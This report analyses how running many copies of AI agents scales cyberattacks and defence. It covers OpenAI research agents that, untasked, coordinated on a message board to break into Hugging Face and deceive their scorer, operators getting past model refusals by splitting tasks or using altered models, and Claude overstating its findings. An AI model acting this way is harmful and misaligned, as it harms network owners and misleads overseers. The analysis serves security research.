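The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n describes fairly well how the message board began. Even if each agent had a tiny chance (p) of leaving a note for others, there were tens of thousands of agents (n), so at least one was likely to do it. Agents started two boards on 8 July, about five hours apart, and the founder of the larger one did not know about the other.

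After that, the formula's assumptions no longer held. It treats p, the chance that a run succeeds, as fixed, but each discovery on the board raised the chances of every agent that read about it. Agents also learned from each other's failures. When one agent tried to force its machine to restart and never came back, others told everyone not to repeat the experiment. Had they been isolated, any number of agents could have ended their runs the same way. The formula also treats n as fixed, but one early success drew hundreds more agents into the attack.

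A simplified example shows how much sharing discoveries can help a group of agents. Suppose a break-in requires three discoveries in a fixed order, and each agent has a 1% chance of making any one of them. An agent working alone has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three, and with 1,200 isolated agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.12%. If the agents instead share each discovery as soon as one of them makes it, and 400 of them work on each step, the chance of completing a step is 1 − 0.99^400, or 98%, and the chance of completing all three is 95%.

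| Chance that one agent makes a given discovery | 1,200 isolated agents | 1,200 agents that share discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 800,000 | 3.6% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 95% |
| 10% | 70% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Sharing makes the most difference when a model can occasionally complete each step but almost never completes all of them in one run. It adds nothing when the model can't do one of the steps at all, and very little when single agents already succeed often. The model in the 1% row would probably appear harmless in a safety test that ran one copy at a time, because a single copy succeeds only about once in a million runs.

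The example favors the group by assuming that agents make their discoveries independently, notice every useful message and never mislead one another, none of which was quite true in July. It also limits the isolated agents to one chance at each step. A single agent that kept its progress and could try each step 400 times would do just as well as the group. In that respect, agents with a message board are more like one very long run than many short ones. On AISI's simulated network, ten copies that each start from the beginning with a tenth of the budget should all fail, but if they shared notes, a later copy could in principle continue from where an earlier one stopped.

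The advantage of a group of agents over a single long run is speed, which usually takes more computing. In *The Great Escape*, an analysis for Cisco's Talos security team, Fetterman (2026) gives the example of four agents that finish a job in half the time one would need but use twice as much computing. Fetterman says the benefit depends on how well the task divides and how well the agents coordinate. An attacker inside a live network may think the extra computing worthwhile, because defenders have less time to react. The Hugging Face attack went from the first private file to administrator-level access within a day, over a weekend.

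This may also explain why a shared forum helped more here than in Anthropic's search for vulnerabilities, where each vulnerability cost about the same to find whether or not the copies had a forum. Finding one vulnerability seldom depends on finding another, whereas almost every step at Hugging Face depended on an earlier one.

### Could one agent have done it?

A few agents made the most important discoveries. One found the credentials and built the dataset that exposed private files, and another was the first to run commands on the servers. OpenAI attributes the main chain of the break-in to "an instance" of the research model. Hugging Face referred to a single autonomous agent system in July and to "the agent" in its later timeline. So a single copy probably had the skill for most of the individual steps.

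It is less clear that a single copy would have put them together. The agent that found the credentials was responding to a request that the board's founder had started there. Other agents had already broken into the outside machine used as the base for the attack. The agent that first ran commands on the servers had a working method of reading files to build on. Without the board, many of the agents might also have had no reason to try. In a sample of 100 that joined during the busiest hour, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour among their reasons, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and the theory that made this valuable had spread through the board.

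Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Most of the milestones they list come from the projects to deceive the scorer, and they do not make the same claim about the break-in. They also say the milestones' difficulty is hard to judge without further experiments. Their strongest example is the experiments that ended the run of the agent carrying them out, because another agent had to receive the result. They question how much of the coordination was useful. By 13 July the agents still had no general way to fool the scorer.

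The investigators lacked a comparison with agents that never found the board. OpenAI selected most of their transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board, so the transcripts cannot show what the tens of thousands of other agents achieved. Nobody has rerun the test with the board closed. OpenAI has restricted access to the research model, and Wijk and colleagues could not query it.

That model's training is also a reason for caution in applying the case to others. OpenAI had trained it to work with other agents, and part of its training took place while agents were using the earlier message boards. Copies of a model without that training might have ignored the first message. GPT-5.6 Sol made up a small share of the attackers, but this doesn't show whether the training mattered, since neither report states how many copies of each model OpenAI launched. Some agents also had far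 larger budgets than OpenAI's customers can buy, and OpenAI found that agents with larger budgets were more likely to join the board. Few criminal groups could afford to run tens of thousands of agents for days.

OpenAI nevertheless expects attackers to copy the approach. It advises companies to stop assuming that an attack will be limited by how much human attackers can pay attention to and coordinate. This is a forecast, but the break-in supports part of it, because the agents divided up the work and built on one another's results without anyone telling them how.

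### The limits of the investigation and the later attacks

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and agreed on seven questions with them. Their remit did not cover the extent of the break-in, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or any wider pattern of similar behaviour. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they state that it made no undisclosed removals that were important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing.

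Over the three visits, the set of transcripts grew from about 285, which covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, to about 1,300, which covered a little over 90% of what happened on the board. The totals of 1,200 and 700 agents are therefore probably close to the truth.

The account of how well the agents cooperated is less reliable. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they left most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Those copies made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues warn that the summaries may "exaggerate the impressiveness and coordination of agent activities". If so, the group's advantage over a single agent was smaller than their report suggests.

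In September, the research organisation Transluce described three attacks by AI agents in addition to the July break-in (Deutscher, 2026, *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm*). It attributed two of them to OpenAI's agents, one on an Australian government website for health statistics and the other on Data USA, a service that displays American public data. It could not establish whose agents were responsible for the third, on a digital library at the University of New Mexico.

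In the Australian case, OpenAI was testing whether agents could answer questions about the country. When public sources did not contain the answers, the agents looked for private data. They obtained unpublished statistics but no patient records. The security company Cloudflare blocked two of their attempts on the main website, but the agents then got in through a server that developers used to test changes. In the earlier calculation, an attacker was shut out for good once the defenders noticed it. That did not happen here, though the published details do not show whether getting in took many copies or one persistent agent.

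## Hacking campaigns run by a few people with many agents

In a growing number of real campaigns, people choose the victims and agents do most of the hacking. These campaigns differ from the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out without being told to.

The first large case to become public was an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, disclosed that November, and attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group ran copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got past the model's safeguards by splitting the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks and claiming to be a security firm testing its clients' defences.

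Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each operation. For example, they approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, or decided which data to take. At its busiest, the system made several requests per second, which no human team could match.

Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude often overstated its results, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. The attackers had to check its findings, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The need for human decisions was another obstacle to expanding the campaign. If each victim required five decisions, a small team could manage the 150 needed for 30 victims, but a thousand victims would have required 5,000.

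### More than 100 companies in three weeks

A year later, another attacker left nearly all of those decisions to the agents. On 25 September 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker began using agents to attack online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. By mid-October, the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and had breached more than 100 companies, according to Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation. The hacker's instructions to the agents were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long.

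The agents used Cairn, a free scaffold for solving multi-step problems. Its author says it was not designed for hacking. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found more than 20 Cairn control panels that their apparently criminal users had left open on the internet. Fourteen of them, with over 1,100 attack projects, probably belonged to this hacker or group.

In *Inside Cairn*, Snorre Fagerland (2026) explains that each target is a separate project with a starting point and a goal. Agents post every fact they discover on a board shared by all the agents on that project, and then decide what to try next. A person can add hints. The board resembles the message board in the Hugging Face attack, except that it serves a single project. The hacker also appears to have automated the supply of targets. A typical task came with a list of shops that software had already confirmed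 to be real, busy and able to take orders.

A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. If failed attempts took as long, the agents spent about 27,600 hours on 1,200 sites in 21 days, which means they worked on about 55 sites at once. An attacker using the same models on one site at a time would have tried about 22 sites in those 21 days and, at the same success rate of roughly 8%, breached about two companies instead of 100. This is a rough estimate, and the true difference is smaller if the agents gave up on hopeless sites early.

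The hacker could add projects without adding staff because the agents were capable enough to run each one for most of a day without help. In 2025, even a state-sponsored group had to keep intervening in its agents' work.

Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens, or about $50 per breached company and $4 per site tried. The agents seemed to run on a mix of DeepSeek's models and Claude Code.

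The harm is much less certain than the number of victims. Fagerland believes the hacker wanted lasting access to payment systems and could make money from that access later. Reuters could not establish how much data the agents took. The farm equipment maker Deere had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the affected site held only product support information.

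A smaller campaign did more confirmed damage. Gambit Security reported in September that an agent-driven campaign had breached 25 companies and stolen at least 600,000 credit card records. The number of companies breached is therefore a poor measure of harm, since some break-ins reach a minor website and others reach a payment database.

### Twelve agents, 44 agents and an unknown number

*BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis in November 2026, describes one person in Taiwan who built a system of 12 agents with separate but sometimes overlapping roles. Some agents maintained the equipment while others looked for vulnerabilities and attacked. The system targeted hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, including banks, universities, military systems and emergency services.

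Acronis confirmed that attackers breached universities and emergency service providers and stole medical and personal data. Its summary does not give the total number of organisations breached, so BOSSAI's success rate is unknown.

Commercial models helped the operator build the system but repeatedly refused to look for vulnerabilities or exploit them. Some responded with requests for proof that the work was legal. Chinese open models also refused, and responded with lectures on the law. The operator then turned to "abliterated" models, which users have altered to remove the tendency to refuse, and ran them on local hardware. These were less effective and lacked computing power. They produced more output than one person could easily handle, and much of it contained mistakes. The operator had told the agents not to interrupt with questions, and they skipped a Honduran military base because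 they classified it as outside their instructions.

The campaign that used CyberStrikeAI, another free hacking scaffold, had more agents but fewer known targets. *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the operator's system divided the work, from exploring targets to stealing data and writing reports, among 44 agents. The agents tested at least 19 identifiable organisations for vulnerabilities, at least 16 of them in Japan. These figures come from TrendAI, Trend Micro's business security division, which analysed an exposed server. The operator's identity, the models used and the number of successful break-ins are unknown.

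The number 44 probably refers to specialised roles. TrendAI describes agents handling different parts of an attack, which is how a scaffold with 44 sets of instructions would work. The number of roles doesn't show how many copies were running. A scaffold could use 44 roles one after another with only one copy active at a time, or start 50 copies of one role to test 50 websites. Without a record of how many sessions ran at once, neither the 44 nor BOSSAI's 12 can be compared with the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face case.

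Even less is known about a criminal group that used several agents to steal thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reported the case, citing Google's threat researchers. The article leaves out which model the group used, how many agents it ran and how many organisations lost credentials. The credentials could have come from thousands of victims or from a few large databases, so it is unclear how widely the theft spread.

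### Spies with longer target lists

State hackers have started to use the same kind of software. On 17 October 2026, a China-linked espionage group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda began using a scaffold named ARTEX. Over the next 11 days, one ARTEX controller attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecom providers and American defence companies (Zorz, 2026, *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*). CrowdStrike confirmed that the group had broken into nine of the organisations and installed a hidden way to get back in.

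ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek. A main agent gave work to planning and worker agents, which kept a shared record of what they had learned. CrowdStrike had not seen the group use AI tools before, and the group's list of targets grew when it used them.

The campaign still relied heavily on its human operator, who gave instructions in Chinese at decision points. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator supplied the agent with authentication keys from a 2022 copy of the organisation's mail directory. The agent used the keys to read mailboxes, and later reached the internal network using another credential from the operator. Extra copies of a model could not have replaced the old keys, so part of the attack's success came from years of earlier spying.

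Zorz also describes a smaller campaign, investigated by the security company Kaspersky, in which an agent sped up the work of attackers who had already breached their victim. The Chinese-speaking attackers targeted schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. They broke into a network by hand, explored it for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. Once they installed an agent based on CyberStrikeAI, it mapped the network in about five hours. A few days later it moved between machines, collected passwords and copied a database in less than an hour.

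### How many attempts succeeded

The table includes one more campaign, from May 2026. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reconstructed it, and Softprom's *AI-Agent Cyberattacks* summarises Unit 42's report. An operator connected a DeepSeek model to a free scaffold and used a single command to set it attacking about 460 targets. Most of the autonomous attempts failed.

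| Campaign | Operator | Model | Agents | Targets attempted | Targets breached | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group | Claude | Many copies, number unknown | About 30 | A handful | Theft of private data |
| Single-command campaign, May 2026 | One person | DeepSeek | Unknown | About 460 | 14 systems | Data theft from 3 devices |
| Six-hour credential theft, reported September 2026 | Criminal group | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Thousands of stolen credentials |
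| Cairn, September–October 2026 | Chinese-speaking criminal | DeepSeek and Claude Code | Unknown | Over 1,200 | Over 100 | Data theft not established |
| CyberStrikeAI, October 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | 44, probably roles | At least 19 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | China-linked espionage group | Mostly DeepSeek | Unknown | Over 200 | At least 9 | Hidden access, stolen mail |
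| BOSSAI, reported November 2026 | One person | Altered local models | 12 roles | Hundreds | Unknown | Theft of medical and personal data |

The success rates that can be calculated are low, at about 8% for the Cairn campaign, 3% for the one in May and less than 5% for Vapor Panda's confirmed intrusions. The rates can't be used to rank the models, because foreign ministries are harder targets than online shops and each investigation counted success differently. Vapor Panda's nine confirmed intrusions are a minimum, because CrowdStrike could confirm only those it could see.

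At success rates this low, the Cairn hacker could have breached about 200 companies either by doubling the list of similar shops or by using a model that succeeded twice as often. Doubling the list works only while there are more suitable shops to attack. Adding targets would not have helped Vapor Panda if the group wanted one particular ministry and the agents had no way in.

### Victims that ordinary tools would have reached

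Criminals were attacking thousands of computers automatically long before AI agents existed. Scanners look for systems with a known vulnerability or a default password, and simple programs break in. An agent adds a victim only if these tools would have missed that victim or the criminals would not have bothered to attack it without the agent.

Much of the evidence suggests that attackers are exploiting familiar weaknesses. Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* (2026), the Japanese report behind the CyberStrikeAI case, finds that they still get in through old, exposed systems and configuration mistakes. In TrendAI's words, "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors", though attackers can now try thousands at once. The report also covers two other attackers. One used AI to help with planning and tools, and got into a server that still had its default password. The other seems to have used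 AI only to write tools and scripts, and ran at least six campaigns against devices with published vulnerabilities or exposed credentials. This second attacker was experienced and might have done much the same without AI.

Some of the Cairn break-ins went further. In one, the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched public records for other systems connected to it. They found a control panel, noticed a subtle flaw in how it handled data and, after hours of trial and error, reported taking control of the server. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, told Reuters that this was "not script kiddie stuff". At a drug company, Vapor Panda's agent combined two flaws and then worked its way up to an administrator's account.

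A scanner that checks for one known flaw at a time would probably have missed both. A skilled person could have found them, but few skilled people would spend 23 hours on a mid-sized online shop for an uncertain reward. Irregular and Ptacek thought AI would end this scarcity of attackers, and the Cairn campaign is the best evidence so far that it is ending.

No one knows how many of the 100 companies fall into this group. An investigator with the agents' logs could estimate the number by running an ordinary scanner against copies of the breached systems, but no one has published such a comparison. Fagerland's most impressive examples may be rare. If 80 of the 100 companies had a well-known flaw, the agents would have added 20 victims that ordinary tools could not reach, and broken into the other 80 before rival criminals did.

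### What held the attackers back

CrowdStrike believes the main obstacle to larger campaigns is the token budget, not the difficulty of building the software. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike compared four groups, two with sophisticated scaffolds and two with simple ones. The groups with simple scaffolds still broke into many organisations.

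The price of tokens depends heavily on the model. In one intrusion, Vapor Panda's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, 14 times the budget that AISI usually allows for its 20-hour simulated attack. At the prices AISI paid, that many tokens would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $1,200 with Claude Opus 4.6. A spy agency could easily afford either amount to attack one ministry. A criminal targeting 1,200 shops would have to pay more than $1.4 million with Claude Opus 4.6 if every shop required as many tokens.

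Attackers have also begun stealing computing power, which suggests that they don't have as much as they want. One of the intruders TrendAI studied targeted AI services to get large amounts of cheap capacity. In October, attackers broke into accounts at OpenCode, an AI coding platform, and spent users' money (Forlini, 2026, *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*). About 1.4% of users were affected, and some lost as much as $1,700. Google found that attackers were also running AI models on their victims' cloud computers. Attackers who steal computing power can run more copies without paying for them, at least until the victim notices the charges.

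BOSSAI was limited mainly by refusals from capable models, which pushed its operator onto weaker models and limited hardware. Running 12 roles did not make up for the loss in quality. Safeguards reduced the danger in this case, but the attackers in 2025 got Claude to help, and the Cairn hacker seems to have used Claude Code without much difficulty. Acronis could not tell how the models would have responded if BOSSAI's operator had forged a letter of permission.

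The operator's attention limited several campaigns. In 2025 people had to check Claude's findings for false ones, and in 2026 Vapor Panda's operator still supplied directions and stolen keys. BOSSAI's operator tried to reduce the attention needed by telling the agents to work without help, and they skipped targets as a result. The Cairn hacker apparently solved this problem for the break-ins, but making money from 100 footholds may take more human effort than obtaining them. That could be why Reuters found so little evidence of theft, though thefts may also have happened without anyone noticing.

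Detection by individual victims did not limit the campaigns much, because an attacker with 1,200 targets loses little when one of them notices. The detections that exposed whole campaigns happened outside the victims' networks. Anthropic could see the 2025 group's activity across all its targets and banned the accounts. Fagerland found the Cairn panels because their owners had not set a password. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private hardware and protects the control panel would avoid both kinds of detection. Google has seen a China-linked group run such a model on hacked cloud computers, where AI companies could not see its activity.

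Too little is public about CyberStrikeAI and the six-hour theft to say what limited either one. The agents in the theft may have run out of credentials to take.

### Who has confirmed these cases

Nearly all the detailed accounts come from companies that sell protection against hacking, and Anthropic sells the model used in the case it reported. These companies have an incentive to publicise alarming cases, but they are often the only ones with access to the attackers' servers, so without their accounts there would be very little evidence.

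The Cairn case has the best independent support. Fagerland did not name the victims, but Reuters reviewed the hacker's Cairn activity and identified them itself. Deere, SharkNinja and two smaller businesses acknowledged an incident, and the engine maker Cummins was investigating one at an outside supplier. Most of the other companies did not reply, so the figure of more than 100 rests largely on the hacker's own system. Agents sometimes report successes that did not happen, as Claude did in 2025.

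Japan's computer emergency centre, JPCERT/CC, has confirmed the general pattern. It worked with foreign security firms and found about 1,000 servers that had probably served as bases for AI-driven attacks since October. Most hosted tools such as ARTEX, according to The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026). The servers appeared to be searching for vulnerabilities and trying to steal configuration files, but the report gives no count of successful break-ins. There may be fewer attackers than servers, since the Cairn hacker alone probably had 14 panels.

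eSecurity Planet's *ARTEX AI Tool Linked to Cyberattacks on Japanese Companies* (2026) reported that investigators had identified eight firms that disclosed breaches. That confirms real damage in Japan, though a company's announcement of a breach seldom shows whether an AI agent caused it.

The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reported that the Italian and Swiss cybersecurity agencies had warned in late November of automated attacks using ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI, Cairn and similar tools. The Italian agency said that the agents could link several minor vulnerabilities into one serious attack, and that even loosely organised attackers could now work at a scale that used to require skilled people. ThreatBook, the Chinese company that had bought CyberStrikeAI in September, withdrew the free version because of the abuse. By then, users had copied the project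 more than 1,300 times on GitHub, and independent versions remained online.

The public record is also biased, because investigators learned about most of these campaigns from servers that careless operators had left exposed. Fagerland saw no obvious state activity on the Cairn panels and assumed that state hackers would know how to secure theirs. More careful groups may succeed more often without appearing in the record.

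### The forecast for 2028 to 2030

According to a March 2026 forecast, "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" might become feasible between 2028 and 2030. These are AI systems that can attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight, at the level of a sophisticated criminal group or possibly an intelligence agency. Besides hacking, such a system might also have to set up its own servers, coordinate many copies, obtain money and computing power, avoid being shut down and improve its methods as defences change.

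The dates come from an extrapolation described in the forecast as naive. It used estimates that the length of task AI models can complete doubles about every seven months in software engineering and every eight months in hacking. In mid-2026, AISI found that the best models could reliably complete hacking tasks that take an expert about 14 hours. A month of expert work, about 160 hours, is three and a half doublings away, or 28 months at the slower rate. That gives a similar date, late 2028. OpenAI's newest models have since broken into AISI's hardened network in every completed run, so models may reach that level sooner, at least for the hacking itself.

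The campaigns of 2026 already meet parts of the definition. Cairn's agents chose their own methods and worked for about a day without help, sharing what they found. TrendAI (2026) reported that, in the first half of 2026, an agent used by China-aligned hackers explored a target's network and moved between its machines on its own. The undirected OpenAI agents at Hugging Face took over an outside machine to use as a base.

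None of these cases shows an agent keeping up an attack on a well-defended network for weeks. People still paid for the tokens, set up the servers, and either found the targets or wrote the software that found them. The operators' own security was also poor by the standards of an intelligence agency, or even a competent criminal gang.

But less capable agents have already done much of the damage. The forecast concerns what one system could do against strong defences. The Cairn hacker attacked ordinary websites, and needed only agents that succeeded about one time in twelve and enough of them running at once to try 1,200 sites.

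## Defenders can run many copies too

The online shops that the Cairn hacker attacked could have run similar agents against their own websites first, for roughly the $4 per site that the attack cost. The usual reply to worries about attackers with many copies is that copies help defenders too. Defenders also have some advantages, since they can read source code that attackers may not have and can test their own systems conspicuously without being blocked. Schneier adds in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that a defender who repairs a vulnerability permanently denies it to every attacker. But that advantage depends on defenders making and installing the repair.

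### Project Glasswing's counts

Project Glasswing is the largest attempt so far to give defenders a head start. Anthropic launched it in April 2026 and gave selected organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, early access to Mythos Preview to search their own software for vulnerabilities. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Anthropic counted at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from the project between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had added another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher because only some partners answered its survey, but those who answered may have been the ones with the most to report.

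The open-source figures are more informative because Anthropic publishes a count for each stage. A candidate is anything a model flags, before anyone checks it. The May figures below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

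| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, the models added 14,947 candidates while the outside firms reviewed 4,476. At that pace, the firms would need more than three years to review the remaining 31,590, even if the models stopped searching.

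About 94% of the reviewed candidates were real, but the rate may be lower among the rest. The candidates sent for review in May were unlikely to be a random sample, according to Echo, a software supply chain security company. Curl's maintainers, by contrast, rejected 19 of the 34 reports that Anthropic sent them, rated six as low severity and had yet to decide on nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Curl is an unusually hard case, because its developers had already fixed much of what AI tools could find.

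Of the project's 5,087 reports to maintainers, 629 have led to a known repair, or 12%, up from 6% in May. Even this rate may be too low, because the reports probably include many that no person checked and that describe no real vulnerability. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity calls the project's results damning, since Anthropic's public ledger marks only 217 of the 37,966 findings as fixed. That comparison is too harsh, because maintainers have never seen most of those findings and Anthropic's dashboard lists more repairs than its ledger. Still, the number of reports without a known repair tripled in five months, from about 1,500 to 4,500.

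Anthropic had also marked 1,654 of the ledger's 7,349 entries, more than a fifth, as duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a match with another of Anthropic's own findings. Its models had therefore reported some vulnerabilities more than once, which gives the people checking them extra work. Garrity took the duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the same vulnerabilities while the reports waited, which doesn't fit that definition.

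### From discovery to an installed patch

A vulnerability stays useful to attackers until the people running the software install a patch, the update that repairs it. Running more copies of an AI model speeds up some of the steps before installation much more than others.

| Step | What more copies can do | What waits for people |
|---|---|---|
| Find a candidate | Search more code at once | Very little |
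| Check it | Reproduce the fault, remove duplicates | Judging how serious it is in real use |
| Report it | Write the report | A maintainer with time to read it |
| Repair it | Draft and test patches | A maintainer's approval |
| Install the patch | Test the update on a replica of the system | Scheduling, official approval, devices that nobody updates |

The 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD went through these steps quickly. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, found that the fix was a single added check in the code. OpenBSD's developers released the fix on 25 March, 13 days before Anthropic announced the discovery.

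Checking is often harder. Mythos rated eight of the first 27 catalogued vulnerabilities as critical, but outside reviewers upheld only one of those ratings. Maintainers rated one of the others as low severity because an attacker would already need a privileged internal password. Severity depends on how people run a program, which its code may not reveal, so more copies reading the same code would probably repeat the mistake.

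By May, serious vulnerabilities found by Mythos had taken an average of two weeks to repair, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Maintainers had repaired only 75 of 530 by then, so the average probably leaves out the slowest cases. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches. AI models can draft patches, but even the best agents failed about a third of the time on the repair benchmark described earlier, so someone still has to check the result. The price of ordinary tools can also limit defenders. A reader of Schneier's blog wrote that their team could not let AI agents use its compiler freely because each licence costs $100,000.

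Organisations that control their own code have fixed vulnerabilities much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 in three weeks, about four times the number of known open-source repairs between May and November. Anthropic says this is because businesses were repairing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

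Glasswing's funding mostly paid for computing. Besides the $100 million in credits, Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Credits can pay for drafting patches as well as searching for flaws, but they don't give volunteer maintainers more time.

Installing patches may be the slowest step. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that known exploited vulnerabilities take a median of 87 days to patch. If a maintainer needs two weeks to write a patch and its users need another 87 days to install it, the vulnerability stays open for about 100 days, however quickly AI found it.

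Zorz (2026) reports in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* that, across 1,293 firms, 86% to 97% of the serious vulnerabilities still open were more than 90 days old. This figure is more alarming, but it is a weaker measure of typical delays, because a firm that repairs most vulnerabilities within days will still accumulate a few old ones.

Keeping vulnerabilities secret is becoming a less reliable way to protect users. Researchers have usually given maintainers 90 days to repair a vulnerability before publishing it. From January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious vulnerabilities and 45 for others, with exceptions for software that is hard to update. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives much the same reason as Torvalds did, that others with AI tools will probably find the same vulnerability. A shorter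 deadline gives attackers less time to find a vulnerability before users learn about it, but it puts more pressure on maintainers who already have too many reports.

### The PHP emergency

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency patches for two critical vulnerabilities that security researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

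Word had leaked before the patches were ready. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes widespread fear that attackers using AI would move faster than the repairs. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. An attacker who hears roughly where a vulnerability lies can concentrate every copy on that part of the code, so even a vague leak can save a lot of searching.

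By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation (SC Media UK, 2026, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). Defenders seem to have done well in the first five days, although it is unclear whether attackers tried and failed or were slow to try. The case is also a poor guide to ordinary vulnerabilities. This one set off a worldwide alarm and led the BBC to restrict its website, and most get much less attention.

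### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens to a conflict when both sides invest more. In their simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks using software vulnerabilities, growing investment favoured attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern they called "offensive-then-defensive scaling". A defending army too small to cover its border leaves gaps for an invader, but a large enough army can cover all of it. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the idea would apply to uses of AI that essentially scale up what people can already do, as running many copies does.

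Suppose a program has 20 vulnerabilities that an outsider could reach. The attacker and the defender each make n independent runs, and each run has a 1% chance of finding any given vulnerability. The chance that one side finds a particular vulnerability is

q = 1 − 0.99^n.

The attacker can use a vulnerability only if the defender has not repaired it. If the defender repairs a share r of what it finds before the attack, the expected number of usable vulnerabilities is

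20 × q × (1 − r × q).

| Runs by each side | Vulnerabilities each side finds | Usable if the defender repairs all it finds | Usable if it repairs half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 69 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 12.7 | 4.6 | 8.7 |
| 300 | 19.0 | 0.9 | 10.0 |
| 500 | 19.9 | 0.1 | 10.0 |

When the defender repairs everything it finds, equal increases in searching by both sides help the attacker until each side finds half of the vulnerabilities, at about 69 runs. Further increases help the defender, because fewer vulnerabilities remain that only the attacker has found. When the defender repairs only half of what it finds, more searching by both sides always helps the attacker. In this example, equal increases can favour the defender only if r is above one half.

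By that standard, Firefox may be close to the stage that favours defenders, while open-source projects with a 12% repair rate would still be in the stage that favours attackers. That rate will rise if maintainers work through their backlog, but the risk depends on how many vulnerabilities they repair before attackers find them.

A head start helps for the same reason. If the defender makes 300 runs and repairs everything it finds before the attacker makes 100, the expected number of usable vulnerabilities falls from 4.6 to 0.6. If the defender repairs only half of what it finds, the number falls only from 8.7 to 6.7. Early access to Mythos therefore helps an organisation much more if it can repair its software quickly.

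The example leaves out several things. Some vulnerabilities are easier to find than others, which helps defenders because both sides tend to find the easy ones first. An attacker with a better model may find vulnerabilities that the defender's copies could never find in any number of runs. Programs also change, and new code brings new vulnerabilities. The Hacker News cites tests by the security company Veracode in which roughly 44% of AI code-generation tasks introduced a security risk.

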